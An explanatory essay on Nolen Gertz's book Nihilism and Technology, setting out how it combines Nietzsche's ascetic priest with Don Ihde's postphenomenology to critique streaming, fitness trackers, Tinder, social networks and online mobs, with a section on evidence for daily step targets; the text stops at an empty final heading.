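# Nolen Gertz's Nihilism and Technology: its argument, its reception and its application to AI

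## What does the book take from Nietzsche and from Don Ihde?

In *Nihilism and Technology* (2018), Nolen Gertz, a philosopher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, argues that people use technologies, especially digital ones, to escape the burdens of being human, chiefly the burden of choosing how to live and taking responsibility for that choice. He takes this diagnosis from the nineteenth-century German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, who described how priests dulled people's suffering without curing it. Gertz argues that devices and apps now do the same. To explain how devices can do this, he draws on the American philosopher Don Ihde, who studied how tools alter the relation between people and their world.

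Rowman & Littlefield published the book, which has 227 pages and nine chapters (the University of Twente also lists a 2024 edition). The first three chapters set out the theory. The next five are case studies, one for each of the methods Nietzsche attributed to priests, and the last, "Google is Dead", draws the conclusions. Most of the chapter titles pun on Nietzsche, such as "Ecce Hulu", "Amor Fitbit" and "Thus Spake Zuckerberg".

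### The promise of leisure

Gertz begins with the belief that technology is meant to free people, and that the more work and effort machines take over, the freer people become. He calls this belief leisure-as-liberation. In a chapter for a Springer volume on the future of engineering, also from 2018, he traces it from Aristotle through Marx to the present.

The hope appears in a passage from Aristotle that Roberts (2022) uses as an epigraph in *The Politics of Playtime*. Aristotle says that if a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre with no hand to guide them, masters would need no slaves. Marx and Engels, in *The German Ideology*, pictured a society where the same person could hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and criticise after dinner.

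The link between the Roomba and the ideal of leisure in Aristotle and Marx may be less direct than it looks. In *Marx on Leisure*, Goldstraw reads Marx through Aristotle and suggests that both saw leisure as a condition people are in while they do certain things, rather than as free time. An evening without chores would not be enough to count. If Goldstraw is right, Gertz is criticizing a reduced version of the older ideal. His complaint about present-day design would still stand, but it would be harder to trace that design back to Aristotle and Marx.

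Gertz's complaint is that people end up serving the technologies that were meant to serve them. Carissa Ma, reviewing the book for the Hong Kong Review of Books, quotes his remark that modern technologies seem to work "by determining ends for us", ends that people then help the technologies to reach. Nietzsche gives a reason to think this is a loss even when nobody minds. He thought that life consists in willing and striving, and in the sentences Ma quotes, Gertz concludes that a will directed only at preserving itself and keeping things as they are has turned against life. On this view, someone whom machines had freed from all effort would have less of a life, however comfortable.

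### Nihilism as evasion

Gertz starts from the everyday meaning of nihilism, roughly "who cares?", and his use of the term differs from the textbook doctrine. In *Does Technology Induce Nihilism?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), John Danaher distinguishes two senses of the word. Metaphysical nihilism is the claim that there are no facts about what is good or what anyone ought to do, while practical nihilism is living as if nothing mattered. A person can accept the metaphysical claim and still keep to a strict personal code. Danaher reads Gertz as writing about behaviour and more or less taking the metaphysics as given.

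Gertz later defined nihilism more sharply. In an Irish Times interview, *Why Nietzsche wouldn't go near social media*, he calls it "a sort of evasiveness" about certain aspects of reality and says he takes this definition from Nietzsche. In its review of Gertz's 2019 book *Nihilism*, Publishers Weekly picks out much the same definition, that nihilism means evading reality "rather than confronting it".

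Under this definition, a nihilist can be busy, sociable and happy, an odd result that Gertz accepts. Poulos (2019), in *Netflix and Nil*, quotes him conceding that people may find their online activities meaningful. Gertz still considers these activities nihilistic because he thinks nihilism lies in the search for a source of meaning outside one's life, and people who search there do not live the life they have. So "who cares?" can only be a starting point, and in *What Nihilism Is Not* Gertz distinguishes nihilism from apathy, pessimism and cynicism.

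Gertz then distinguishes passive from active nihilism. Passive nihilists accept the values around them without asking what those values are worth. Active nihilists question inherited values and break them down to make room for others. Danaher connects passive nihilism with Jean-Paul Sartre's idea of bad faith, in which people disown responsibility for a choice by pretending they had no choice.

Nietzsche distinguished active from passive nihilism a little differently. In notes from the 1880s, which editors published after his death as *The Will to Power*, active nihilism is a sign of strength, in which a spirit has outgrown its old goals and destroys them. Passive nihilism is a sign of fatigue, in which the spirit has also stopped believing in the old values but lacks the strength to set itself new ones. Gertz's passive nihilist, by contrast, goes along with the reigning values. In *A Way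 out of Techno-limbo*, Miller defends this sort of freedom with the sources by comparing Nietzsche's role in Gertz's book to Virgil's in Dante. He argues that Nietzsche is there to guide the journey and that Gertz is not offering Nietzsche scholarship.

One line in the notes does suit Gertz's purpose exactly. When passive nihilism sets in, Nietzsche writes, whatever relieves, heals, calms or stupefies comes to the front, in religious, moral, political or aesthetic disguise. Gertz in effect adds a technological disguise to the list. (Whether passive nihilism can turn into the active kind is a harder matter, and the book's way out depends on it.)

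### The priest as a bad doctor

Gertz takes the ascetic priest from the third essay of Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887). Nietzsche asks why so many people have honoured self-denial, when it looks like life working against itself. He answers that the contradiction is only apparent, because the ascetic ideal, his name for the ideal of self-denial, is a means by which weakened life preserves itself. The ascetic priest is the person who administers this ideal.

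This priest must be sick himself to understand the sick, yet strong enough to command them. His central skill is redirecting blame. When people in pain look for someone to blame, the priest agrees that someone is at fault but tells each sufferer that it is the sufferer himself. This stops the herd from tearing itself apart, so Nietzsche counts the priest among the forces that preserve life, even though he seems to be its enemy.

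Nietzsche will hardly let anyone call him a doctor, though, because he fights the patient's displeasure and leaves the sickness alone. He has five methods, which Gertz calls human-nihilism relations:

- Self-hypnosis lowers the feeling for life to its minimum. The ascetic stops wanting, loving and hating, and reaches something like an animal's hibernation.
- Mechanical activity crowds suffering out. Consciousness is a narrow room, Nietzsche says, and one task after another leaves little space in it for pain.
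- Petty pleasures are small, regular doses of satisfaction, most often the satisfaction of pleasing someone else. Helping or praising brings a slight feeling of superiority, and the priest prescribes it as love of one's neighbour.
- Herd instinct draws the weak together. Members forget their dislike of themselves in their pleasure at seeing the community thrive.
- Orgies of feeling shake people out of numbness with a burst of anger, fear, revenge or hope. The priest's favourite instrument here was guilt, with which he turned the sick person into a sinner.

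The priest's methods relieve suffering without curing it. In the Irish Times interview, Gertz judges them all together, saying that they saved society from destruction but deepened its nihilism. Nietzsche distinguishes between them. He calls the first four innocent, at least by modern standards, and grants that hypnotic self-denial released countless people from their depression. It is the orgies of feeling that he accuses of making sick people sicker. In his account, the sufferer already has a pain whose cause remains untreated. The priest explains it as punishment, which adds a tormented conscience, then offers more remorse as the remedy for both, and his followers end up crying out for more pain.

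Gertz's broader reading has some support, since Nietzsche also says of the priest in general that he poisons the wound while he soothes it. But in Nietzsche's account, people get worse through guilt. An argument that watching television or counting one's steps makes people sicker needs another mechanism, which the priest's example does not provide.

Nietzsche had already applied the diagnosis to people without a God. Late in the essay, he considers whether modern science opposes the ascetic ideal and decides that it is the ideal's newest form, because scientists keep an unconditional faith in truth. He concludes that human beings would rather will nothingness than not will at all. Gertz argues similarly against transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of body and mind, including ageing and death. Greenaway (2018), in *Nihilism and Technology – Book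 Review*, reports that Gertz calls it "Traditional Moral Values 2.0". The perfected human of the future replaces the dead God, but the dissatisfaction with being human remains.

### From Heidegger to Ihde

Nietzsche wrote about priests, so Gertz needs an account of technology from somewhere else. The obvious candidate is Martin Heidegger, the twentieth-century German philosopher, who held that the danger lies in a way of seeing, which he called *Gestell*, or enframing, and not in any machine. Under enframing, people see everything in nature only as a resource, such as a river as a source of electric power, and no longer see that they could be anything but nature's users. Gertz goes further in a sentence that Ma quotes, writing that people too have become "instruments for technology".

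Gertz accepts this criticism of technology but rejects the conclusions Heidegger drew from it. Poulos explains that Heidegger hoped to recover meaning through thinking, which Gertz finds far too passive, and that Heidegger blamed technology, as an outside influence, for humanity's failure to reach its destiny. John Sullins, in a review also titled *Nihilism and Technology*, groups the French thinker Jacques Ellul with Heidegger because both treated technology as a force beyond human control. Gertz can't accept that premise, because if technology overpowers people, they are its victims and aren't evading anything.

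Ihde gives him a way to avoid the problem. Postphenomenology, Ihde's approach, studies particular technologies in use rather than asking what Technology is in general. It takes from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the idea that consciousness is always consciousness of something, so the relation between person and world comes first, and neither is complete without it. A technology can stand inside that relation in different ways, and in *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990) Ihde distinguished four human-technology relations. In his shorthand, an arrow marks where a person's attention goes, and brackets mark what the technology merges with.

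| Relation | What happens | Everyday example | Shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | A person perceives the world through the technology and stops noticing it | Glasses | (I–technology) → world |
| Hermeneutic | A person reads the technology to learn about the world | A thermometer | I → (technology–world) |
| Alterity | A person deals with the technology almost as with another being | A cash machine | I → technology (–world) |
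| Background | The technology shapes the situation while nobody attends to it | Central heating | – |

Gertz also draws on two other ideas from Ihde. One is multistability, the idea that a technology has no fixed essence and becomes one thing or another through use. In Gertz's example, someone who stabs another person with a fork makes the fork a weapon and himself a potential murderer, though nothing in the fork's material determined either result.

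The other idea is that when a technology amplifies one part of experience, it always reduces another. Ihde's usual example is the dentist's probe, which lets the dentist feel tiny cracks that a finger would miss, but not the tooth's warmth and wetness. According to Ma, Gertz particularly stresses one loss, which is that people become less aware that a device is shaping what they do as it extends what they can do. Ma's example is Pokémon Go, a phone game that overlays creatures on the player's surroundings. It absorbs players so thoroughly that its makers built in reminders to watch the real street.

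### Joining the two

Gertz (2016) combines postphenomenology with Nietzsche in *Postphenomenology and Nihilism*, the abstract of a conference talk. It begins with the faith people show when they blame a particular device for disappointing them but go on trusting devices in general. Gertz proposes that postphenomenology can show how technology mediates this faith, and that Nietzsche can show how faith mediates technology. He suggests that technology is nihilism's "greatest mediator", although one might expect it to be nihilism's enemy because it has neither God nor soul in it.

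By March 2018, when CIPS (2018), a policy-studies centre in Ottawa, hosted a lecture by Gertz, he was opening with the idea of leisure as liberation instead of faith and closing with a call to rehabilitate responsibility. The Springer chapter follows the same plan, and in it Gertz derives a new set of relations. The human-nihilism relations are Nietzsche's five, which people can enter into without technology. In the nihilism-technology relations, a device dulls people. The book devotes a chapter to each of these digital versions: techno-hypnosis, data-driven activity, pleasure economics, herd networking and orgies of clicking.

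Technologies and nihilism mediate each other. Technologies mediate nihilism when they shape people's wish to get away from themselves and give it an outlet. Nihilism mediates technologies when the same wish guides what companies design and what people want from technology. Gertz's remarks on Netflix in Mare's interview *Why we don't want freedom of choice* illustrate both directions. He says the company first presented itself as a giant library, then realised that viewers would rather not choose and gave them recommendations and autoplay, which now spare them the choice. This is his own account of the company's history, and he gives no figures for it. Explaining the example takes both Ihde's concepts, which can describe how autoplay steers an evening, and Nietzsche's, which can explain why viewers welcome the steering.

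The final part of the relation is an attitude in which people treat the device as if they could not do otherwise. Both Greenaway and Umbrello (2020), in another review titled *Nihilism and Technology*, put this point at the centre of Gertz's synthesis. Gertz illustrates the attitude with a habit of speech that makes a lost day sound outside people's control. They say they can't believe they spent all day on the computer, but never that they can't believe they are not taking responsibility for having done so.

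Gertz can call this an evasion because technologies are multistable. If the user could have used the same laptop for some other purpose, or left it shut, then the feeling of having had no choice is false, and the user is in something like Sartre's bad faith. The argument is weaker where a technology leaves little room for other uses. For example, an employee whose manager requires the software is not obviously pretending to have no choice.

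Nietzsche's five methods do not seem to map onto Ihde's four relations. Gertz speaks of "parallels" between the two sets, but Ihde classifies relations by where a technology stands between a person and the world, while Nietzsche classifies methods by how a remedy dulls pain. A fitness tracker, for example, can fall under three of Ihde's relations. When it is forgotten on the wrist, it belongs to the background. A wearer who checks the step count is in a hermeneutic relation with it, and one who obeys its command to "Move!" is treating it rather like another person. Gertz puts all three uses under data-driven activity. He keeps Ihde's idea of mediation but makes little use of the four relations.

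## What are the five ways in which digital technology is said to serve nihilism?

In all five case studies, Gertz gives technology companies the role of the priest. They offer relief, which people get by giving up a decision or an effort that used to be theirs. According to Sullins, Gertz thinks technologists first make people loathe their own weaknesses, as priests did, and then promise an app to overcome them. But when Mare asked Gertz about public anger at Facebook and Twitter, he replied that people were criticising the wrong thing, because "the problem is us, the users".

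According to reviewers, two of the chapters draw on evidence about users, including figures on how long people spend watching video and research on how they use the dating app Tinder. They say the chapters on self-tracking, social networks and online mobs rest mainly on Gertz's interpretation of products and public behaviour. The charge of nihilism depends on people's motives, which Gertz has to infer in all five cases because even the figures record only behaviour.

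### Techno-hypnosis

Gertz gave The Irish Times drinking and medication as everyday examples of self-hypnosis, and Netflix as a technological one. Screens relieve people of the burden of being alone with their thoughts. In a passage that Danaher quotes from the book, someone wakes and turns on the television to fill what might otherwise be "nothing but silence and your own thoughts". They turn it off to leave the house, find more screens on the bus, in the mall and on their watch, then turn the television back on when they get home.

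Streaming removes the pauses that television left. Viewers no longer wait a week for an episode, and with recommendations and autoplay they need not stop to choose the next one. Anyone who tires of a series can switch to the news or a video game. Danaher reports that Gertz also objects to the programmes themselves, because large teams produce them to a formula (endless comic-book sequels, for example) and they make audiences more alike. Viewers know all this and worry aloud about turning into zombies, but they carry on because they enjoy it, so they are complicit in their own hypnosis.

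Pokémon Go is another example of techno-hypnosis. Its players walk around outdoors, but this evidently doesn't protect them if their attention stays on the creatures. Sullins describes it as the app for people desperate to numb an existential dread. In Danaher's summary, techno-hypnosis makes people lose the larger sense of themselves and learn to look for meaning in imaginary worlds.

Danaher once defended a similar view in a paper arguing that automation makes people passive, but he has since become more optimistic. He objects that Gertz's chapter defines "reality" poorly, and that leaving reality may be impossible, since real things happen to people in virtual environments too. He also argues that the danger lies in passivity, whereas some games and virtual worlds require active participation and can help players develop skills, including the skill of acting morally. Watching television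 might be bad for someone who does nothing else, but that doesn't make all screen use bad.

Gertz can answer the point about reality, because he doesn't believe in a separate real world either. Poulos quotes him saying that there is "only the world of experience", with no cyber world apart from it. The viewer must then be evading something within that one world, such as a decision about how to live. This makes the charge more coherent but harder to prove, since Gertz can no longer treat watching a screen as proof that the viewer has gone somewhere else.

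Gertz and Danaher disagree less about games than they seem to. *Is Technology Helping us Avoid Reality?* (2017), from the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre for digital content, describes a lecture in which Gertz used "consciousness-raising video games" and interactive artworks as examples of technology that designers could build to awaken responsibility. So a year before the book, he had already accepted that games don't have to hypnotise people. He would probably still deny that skill is enough. A player who becomes very good at a game while using it to put off every other decision would pass Danaher's test but not Gertz's. The viewing figures can't show who is right, because three hours in front of a screen may be numbing for one person and absorbing for another.

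### Data-driven activity

Gertz's ordinary example of mechanical activity is doing what the boss says, and his digital example is doing "whatever your Fitbit says". The chapter covers both work and leisure. Sullins lists Amazon warehouse workers and Uber drivers as the successors of workers who followed a punch card, and Fitbit and Apple Watch wearers as their counterparts in leisure.

Blue Labyrinths' *Self Tracking* (2024) recounts a watchdog's finding that handheld barcode scanners let an employer monitor warehouse workers to the "nearest second". The monitoring was precise enough to break privacy law and potentially make workers justify every break. This is a good example of data-driven activity but a poor example of people evading their freedom, because a job in which the scanner sets the pace has already taken that choice from the worker. The work may still numb them, as Nietzsche thought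 labour did.

The Fitbit is the better test, because most people who wear one bought it and can take it off. There are exceptions, and Blue Labyrinths also cites the scholar Btihaj Ajana on the wellness programmes that Target, BP, Barclays and other companies run for employees. The device counts a day's steps, which wearers could never have done for themselves, but they may attend less to what they can feel, such as tiredness, a sore knee or the pleasure of the walk. Miller says that someone who focuses steadily on data about health may stop attending to health itself, and he compares such people to a big cat pacing its cage.

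The manufacturer sets the Fitbit user's goal. *Is a Fitbit a Diary?*, a paper on self-tracking as autobiography, retells an essay by the humourist David Sedaris, whose Fitbit tingled on his wrist to celebrate every 10,000 steps. Sedaris soon passed the recommended baseline and kept going. When his partner asked why twelve thousand wasn't enough, he answered, "my Fitbit thinks I can do better."

Sedaris is joking, but the joke shows which decision he has handed over to the device. He still decides whether to walk, and he has even exceeded the manufacturer's target, but he no longer judges for himself whether he has done enough or what the walking is for. He also talks as if the ambition were the device's, which is the attitude Gertz describes in people who treat a technology as though they had no choice. At the end of the book, Gertz warns of people caught in "an endless cycle of never being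 satisfied" with their own improvement, a description that fits a step count that can always go higher.

Research on people who track themselves gives a more mixed picture. In a dissertation that followed users over time and drew on their diaries, Smirnova criticises the arbitrary benchmarks, inaccurate measurements and commercial interests behind self-tracking, but also calls it "a deeply meaningful practice" and argues that it shapes a person's sense of self in complex ways. This supports Gertz's view that a tracker does more than supply information, but not the comparison to a caged cat.

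### The 10,000-step target

Gertz told Mare that "there's no foundation" for the 10,000 steps on a smartwatch and that the number could just as easily be 5,000 or 15,000. He is right about the number's origin. According to Delaney (2026), in *10,000 steps was never the magic number*, a Japanese company launched a pedometer after the 1964 Tokyo Olympics and, as marketing, named it the Manpo-kei, or "10,000 steps meter". Delaney also quotes the American professor Greg Hager, who says Japanese researchers chose the figure because an average man who walked that far burned about 3,000 calories. Either way, nobody had derived it from evidence on disease or death. *Daily steps and all-cause mortality* (2022), a pooled analysis of 15 groups of people, still began by noting that there was "little evidence" for the recommendation.

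Much more evidence has appeared since Gertz spoke. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Daily steps and health outcomes in adults*, reviewed 57 studies that had measured people's steps with devices and then followed their health, and they pooled 31 of these. Compared with people who took 2,000 steps a day, those who took 7,000 had:

- a 47% lower risk of dying from any cause (with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 54%)
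- a 25% lower risk of developing cardiovascular disease
- a 38% lower risk of dementia
- a 22% lower risk of depressive symptoms
- a 14% lower risk of type 2 diabetes.

The risk of developing cancer was 6% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. For deaths, cardiovascular disease, dementia and falls, additional steps bring less benefit beyond around 5,000 to 7,000 a day. According to the University of Sydney's *Rethink the 10,000 a day step goal, study suggests* (2025), the reduction in deaths at 7,000 steps was almost identical to that at 10,000. Ding and colleagues found that the risk of other outcomes, including diabetes and depressive symptoms, kept falling steadily as steps rose.

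These are associations, and illness can make people walk less, just as walking less can lead to illness. Ding and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the results as moderate, and they had only two studies on dementia and no analysis by age. The best number of daily steps may also depend on the person. Cockerill (2026), in *Study Reveals Optimal Number of Daily Steps to Offset Sitting Down*, reports that very sedentary people did best at 9,000 to 10,000 steps in a 2024 study of a single group. Walks4all (2026) reports that a new pooled analysis found a 13% lower risk of death for every additional 1,000 steps among older adults, who averaged about 5,700.

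So Gertz was right that the target began without a foundation, but wrong to suggest that any number would do. Most of the benefit comes well before 15,000 steps, while 5,000 is a fairly good guess. In March 2026, Australia's government advised adults who can walk and who track their steps to aim for 7,000 or more. Clarke (2026), in *7,000 Steps a Day*, warns that this "isn't a magic number" either, only a benchmark for large populations. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Australian 24-Hour Movement Guidelines for Adults (18-64 years) and Older Adults* (2026) also recommend muscle strengthening, balance exercises and seven to nine hours of sleep for most adults, none of which a step count measures.

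The better evidence does little to weaken the philosophical argument, which does not depend on the step target being arbitrary. A wearer could obey a well-founded target of 7,000 steps as passively as a marketing slogan. Another could read the research, decide that a longer life is worth an hour's walking, and use the same watch to keep to that decision. Gertz's complaint applies only to the first wearer, even if both take the same number of steps.

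### Pleasure economics

In Gertz's view, Kickstarter, where people ask strangers to fund their projects, offers the petty pleasure of helping others and feeling slightly superior. A backer decides which few of the many requests deserve support and, for a couple of hundred dollars, enjoys what Sullins describes as the satisfaction of a rich patron. The feeling of power comes partly from turning down the rest.

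Airbnb and Uber extend this to the so-called sharing economy, in which people rent out a room or drive others in their own car. Miller, who thinks this may be the strongest and most original part of the book, explains that sharing sounds ethical, efficient and good for the planet, so users can feel virtuous while they consume. Gertz, however, sees owners judging their customers. Ma likewise reports that Gertz finds discriminatory and power-seeking behaviour beneath the talk of sharing.

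Tinder removes even the appearance of generosity. Users see a profile and swipe to accept or reject it. Gertz argues, in a passage that Poulos quotes, that their aim isn't necessarily to meet others or to have sex with them but "to swipe others", and that the app offers the power of judging and "the pleasure of cruelty". He explains that decent people can enjoy this because they can think of swiping both as human contact, so it doesn't feel like a waste of time, and as a game, so it doesn't feel as if anyone gets hurt. This lets them be brutal without feeling brutal. Swiping offers relief through a brief sense of power, but Gertz says it also means "reducing others and oneself to nothing" while feeling guilty about it. He adds that it soon becomes tedious.

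Tinder fits Nietzsche's method less well than Kickstarter does. The priest's petty pleasure was giving pleasure to somebody else, which rejecting a profile does not do. Nietzsche writes about enjoying cruelty mostly elsewhere in the *Genealogy*, where he discusses punishment and debt. Gertz connects the two pleasures through the feeling of superiority that both involve.

His evidence about Tinder is also too weak to support his conclusion. He told Mare that "very, very few swipes result in a date", without giving a figure, and took this to show that the thrill lies in judging. But we would expect a low rate even if every user wanted only to meet someone. If everyone accepts one profile in five, both people must accept before they can talk, and their choices are independent, then one swipe in 25 produces a match. If one match in ten then leads to a date, only one swipe in 250 does.

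Miller goes further than Gertz's "not necessarily" and reports, from the research in the book, that most users seem to be there to reject people and feel superior. Swiping behaviour alone can't establish that motive, since a user who rejects fifty profiles may be cruel, bored, curious, shy or particular. To support Gertz, a study of motives would have to show that users enjoy rejecting people for its own sake and that this matters more to them than meeting anyone. A questionnaire might not reveal this, because few people would admit to the pleasure and, on Gertz's account, many don't notice it.

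### Herd networking

Gertz sees Nietzsche's herd instinct in the vocabulary of social networks, such as Twitter's use of "followers". He compares Facebook to a religion that makes every user a missionary, but whose "holiest texts are blank". In the passage that Poulos quotes, Gertz describes Facebook, Instagram and Reddit as empty spaces that the herd has to fill with its own scripture.

Users join because others are there, and they post to hold the others' attention. Their posts give their friends a reason to stay, so each user helps to keep the herd together. In Poulos's summary, people become brands that serve their followers to the detriment of their own personhood. Greenaway describes Facebook as "the platform that you can hate but never leave". Miller writes that the herd gives its members "community, strength, security", but that in return they give up individuality, autonomy and inner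 strength.

Gertz's most unusual example is the emoji. According to Ma, he calls emojis a "ready-made, corporate-designed language" that users can never make their own, because each symbol refers back to the Unicode Consortium, the body that standardises them, and in effect advertises for it. Users express their feelings by choosing from a set that someone else drew up. English speakers also inherit a language they didn't design, but anyone can coin a word and hope it catches on, whereas a committee decides which emojis exist. Users do give emojis new meanings, as they did with the aubergine, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the language never becomes theirs.

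This chapter depends heavily on interpretation. A word like "followers" is little evidence of why someone opens an account, and a person who uses Facebook to keep in touch with a sister abroad is not obviously part of a herd. There is also a tension with Nietzsche, whose herd animals lose themselves in the group, whereas social networks encourage people to display themselves all day. Poulos's remark about brands suggests a way to reconcile the two, since users shape the self they display to please the group.

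### Orgies of clicking

Gertz's everyday example of an orgy of feeling is a football match. He says the online version is what people now call cancel culture, in which you log into Twitter and "find out who you get to attack that day". The chapter also covers trolling, mass shaming and doxing (publishing someone's private details).

In the cycle Miller describes, people who have had to suppress their emotions break out in wild and pointless rage, receive forgiveness, and are then ready for the next outbreak. The internet makes each stage easier. Users can hide behind a pen name, a like or a repost takes little effort, and thousands of small contributions can ruin a career before anyone has checked the accusation. Participants escape emptiness and the sense that nothing they do matters by briefly having an effect on the world. Sullins includes putting "a troll in office" among these effects.

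The harm reaches further here than in the other chapters, because a mob hurts other people while a binge-watcher mostly wastes their own time. In a sentence that Greenaway quotes, Gertz writes that technologies for distracting people from suffering become technologies "used for inflicting suffering on the world". Gertz's own contribution is the claim that people join mobs to escape themselves, but the damage mobs do is not evidence for that claim. Someone who reposts an accusation against an abusive employer may be fleeing an empty life or may just be angry at the employer. The title of Gertz's 2017 lecture, "From Techno-Hypnosis to Orgies of Activism", suggests that he would also apply the diagnosis to political campaigners, for whom it needs the most support.

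Online mobs also blame somebody else, which lets their members feel righteous, whereas Nietzsche's priest taught sufferers to blame themselves. If technology companies are the new priests, they have kept the emotional outbursts that the priest encouraged but dropped the guilt, which Nietzsche thought did most of the harm to the people taking part.

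## Does the argument succeed, and does the book offer a way out?

In his last chapter, "Google is Dead", Gertz looks for a way out of the five methods. The title adapts a scene from Nietzsche's *The Gay Science* (1882), in which a madman tells a crowd that God is dead and that we have killed him. His listeners already don't believe in God, but they haven't noticed how much of their morality depended on that belief. Gertz thinks people have since found something else to depend on, and his main example is Google.

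### Google in the place of God

In Miller's summary, search engines and their offshoots, such as satellite maps and digital assistants, promise to take over whatever God used to do for people. "Good" and "evil" also change their meaning. Google's old motto was "Don't be evil", and evil now comes to mean whatever doesn't work or gets in the way of results. Gertz calls this standard "a moral worldview of self-perpetuation", though it looks purely practical. He adds that technology companies, like ascetic priests, believe their principles should apply to everyone.

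Poulos reports that Gertz considers technology better than God in one respect, since people can use it to escape their humanity without having to believe in anything. This is hard to reconcile with Gertz's 2016 talk, which began with people's faith in devices. He can probably hold both views if faith means reliance rather than stated belief. For example, someone may have no opinion of Google and still act on its answer to a question about their marriage.

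Sullins says Gertz hopes that Silicon Valley's iconoclasts will one day proclaim that Google is dead and that they have killed it. This is a better description of the chapter than Greenaway's, which is that it calls for the death of Google as Nietzsche called for the death of God. Nietzsche was reporting a death he thought had already happened, whereas most people online were still using Google in 2018.

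Even then, people might only look for new Googles, as they once looked for new gods. For example, Gertz told The Irish Times that when users began to post the hashtag "Delete Facebook", articles soon appeared about what the new Facebook should be. He concluded that the problem was much deeper than Mark Zuckerberg.

Replacing one service with another isn't always evasion, though. Someone who leaves a network because it sells their attention to advertisers, and joins one that doesn't, may have asked the kind of question Gertz wants people to ask. The hashtag shows that people wanted a substitute, but not why they wanted one.

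### From passive to active nihilism

Gertz's hope depends on the claim that passive nihilism may lead to active nihilism. People first see technologies as a way to become better and more productive, but then find that they are never satisfied with how much better they have become. Gertz thinks this brings them "toward being able to question" whether they know what "better" means. In the closing lines that Poulos quotes, he also asks what the improvement is for and whether people want it only to avoid being who they are.

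In Miller's reconstruction, a passive nihilist assumes that new technology means progress and doubts any value that would count against it. If this doubt spreads, the person eventually doubts the value of technological progress itself, and can then choose to go on to question everything else.

Miller doesn't believe the doubting would spread. He argues that people who have hypnotised themselves and joined a herd are less likely to question their basic values, and concludes that "passivity begets passivity". He also warns that readers who are told otherwise may carry on as before, confident that their own nihilism will rescue them in time.

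Gertz does not seem to have answered Miller in print, but his account of Christianity contains a possible reply. He argues that the priests' remedies strengthened nihilism until it destroyed people's faith in the priests and in God. This did not require anyone to become active first. Gertz told The Irish Times that something similar was happening to technology companies. People who learn what Google has been doing in China may wonder whether they took its idea of evil for granted, much as people came to question the Catholic Church.

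This answers half of Miller's objection, since disappointment can end people's trust in a company even if they were passive until then. But it doesn't explain how they would then create their own values, and Gertz's historical example suggests that they wouldn't, since the people who lost God went looking for new gods. Gertz seems to know this. He told the newspaper that "we're not aware enough", and early in the pandemic he remarked in an interview with del Val in *The Nihilist Smiled* that teenage rebellion often ends in conformism instead of revolution.

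Gertz's passive nihilists, unlike Nietzsche's, aren't exhausted, which helps him here. They have only failed to ask what their values are worth, so they could start asking. If he means only that dissatisfaction makes it possible to ask, he is probably right, but most people may never do so.

Active nihilism has its own risk. Gertz told del Val that nihilists evade reality by trying either to destroy it or to ignore it, which would make destruction another form of evasion. In The Irish Times, he distinguishes active nihilism by its purpose, which is to create. But nobody can be sure in advance whether their own destruction is creative or evasive. When del Val asked where nihilism had its strongest impact, Gertz named the Russian Nihilists, who wanted to destroy what they saw as tyranny and whose assassinations culminated in the killing of the Tsar in 1881.

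Gertz asks for something much milder from his readers. Miller explains that he wants them to become more aware of how they use their devices, not to abandon them. They should notice when they equate human progress with technological progress, and when they use technology to make people happier in a situation without asking why those people are unhappy there. For example, a company might buy a meditation app for its exhausted staff without examining their working hours.

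The staff may already know why they are unhappy and still be unable to change their hours. Awareness is more useful to someone deciding how to spend a free evening than to someone whose employer chooses the software they use. Gertz comes close to admitting this problem when he tells del Val that a person has to be privileged enough to enjoy nihilism. He says the Russian Nihilists acted on behalf of the serfs because the serfs "were too busy being serfs to ...".

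Gertz made his most concrete proposal in his 2017 lecture, where he recommended interactive artworks and consciousness-raising video games. The ADAPT Centre says he focused on alterity relations, in which a person deals with a device almost as if it were someone else, and on how these can awaken people to responsibility. This would partly answer Miller's objection, because the prompt to reflect would come from outside the passive user. But a player who reflects whenever the game prompts them resembles a Fitbit wearer who gets up when the device displays "Move!". The game would have to let players refuse or argue back, and they would have to keep up the habit after they stopped playing.

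### Reasons to prefer active nihilism

Even if people could become active nihilists, Gertz would need a reason they should. Danaher, who reads him as taking metaphysical nihilism for granted, asks how anyone can justify favouring active nihilism if there are no facts about value. It may be just a preference, but then there seems little point in arguing for it. Danaher admits that critics often accuse self-confessed nihilists of contradicting themselves, and says one could criticise Nietzsche on similar grounds.

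Danaher also notes that some nihilists have recommended a way of life. In *The Myth of Sisyphus*, Albert Camus accepts that existence is absurd and argues that people must embrace the absurdity and live as well as they can. But the example doesn't show why anyone else ought to live as Camus recommends, which is what Gertz needs to show.

Gertz has since defined nihilism as evading reality. On that definition, the charge of self-contradiction fails, because he can criticise nihilism without holding that nothing has value. He told del Val that many people would reject the definition and say that nihilism means rejecting false beliefs. Even on his own definition, he still has to explain what is wrong with evading reality, especially when it makes people happy.

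He might do this by appealing to values people already have. Many viewers worry that television is turning them into zombies, so Gertz can ask why they keep watching without bringing in a standard of his own. He does something similar when he offers del Val "Don't worry, be happy" as a nihilistic aphorism. He says it is hard to disagree with until you ask people what they mean by "happy".

This works for people who are uneasy about how they live. But suppose a woman thinks hard about what her evenings of television are for and decides that she likes them. If she counts as an active nihilist, Gertz objects only to unexamined habits. If she is still evading reality, he needs a standard that she doesn't share. Nietzsche's view that life consists in striving would supply one, but she could reasonably ask why she should accept it.

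Danaher agrees that people should question the values they inherit, but he finds this criticism of technology "a lot less novel" without the word nihilism. He mentions Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger's *Re-engineering Humanity* and Shannon Vallor's *Technology and the Virtues* as books with a similar message. Even an admirer, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, describes Gertz as joining "a growing choir of critical voices", in an endorsement that the bookseller Wob reproduces.

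Gertz adds something to the familiar complaint that companies impose passivity on people. Better companies or stricter laws might end imposed passivity, but Gertz believes people want to be rid of their choices. If he is right, they will look for another company to take those choices away. Researchers could test this distinctive claim by following people who quit a service. The claim doesn't depend on the word nihilism, so Danaher is right about the label, though he underrates the argument.

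### Nietzsche as a guide

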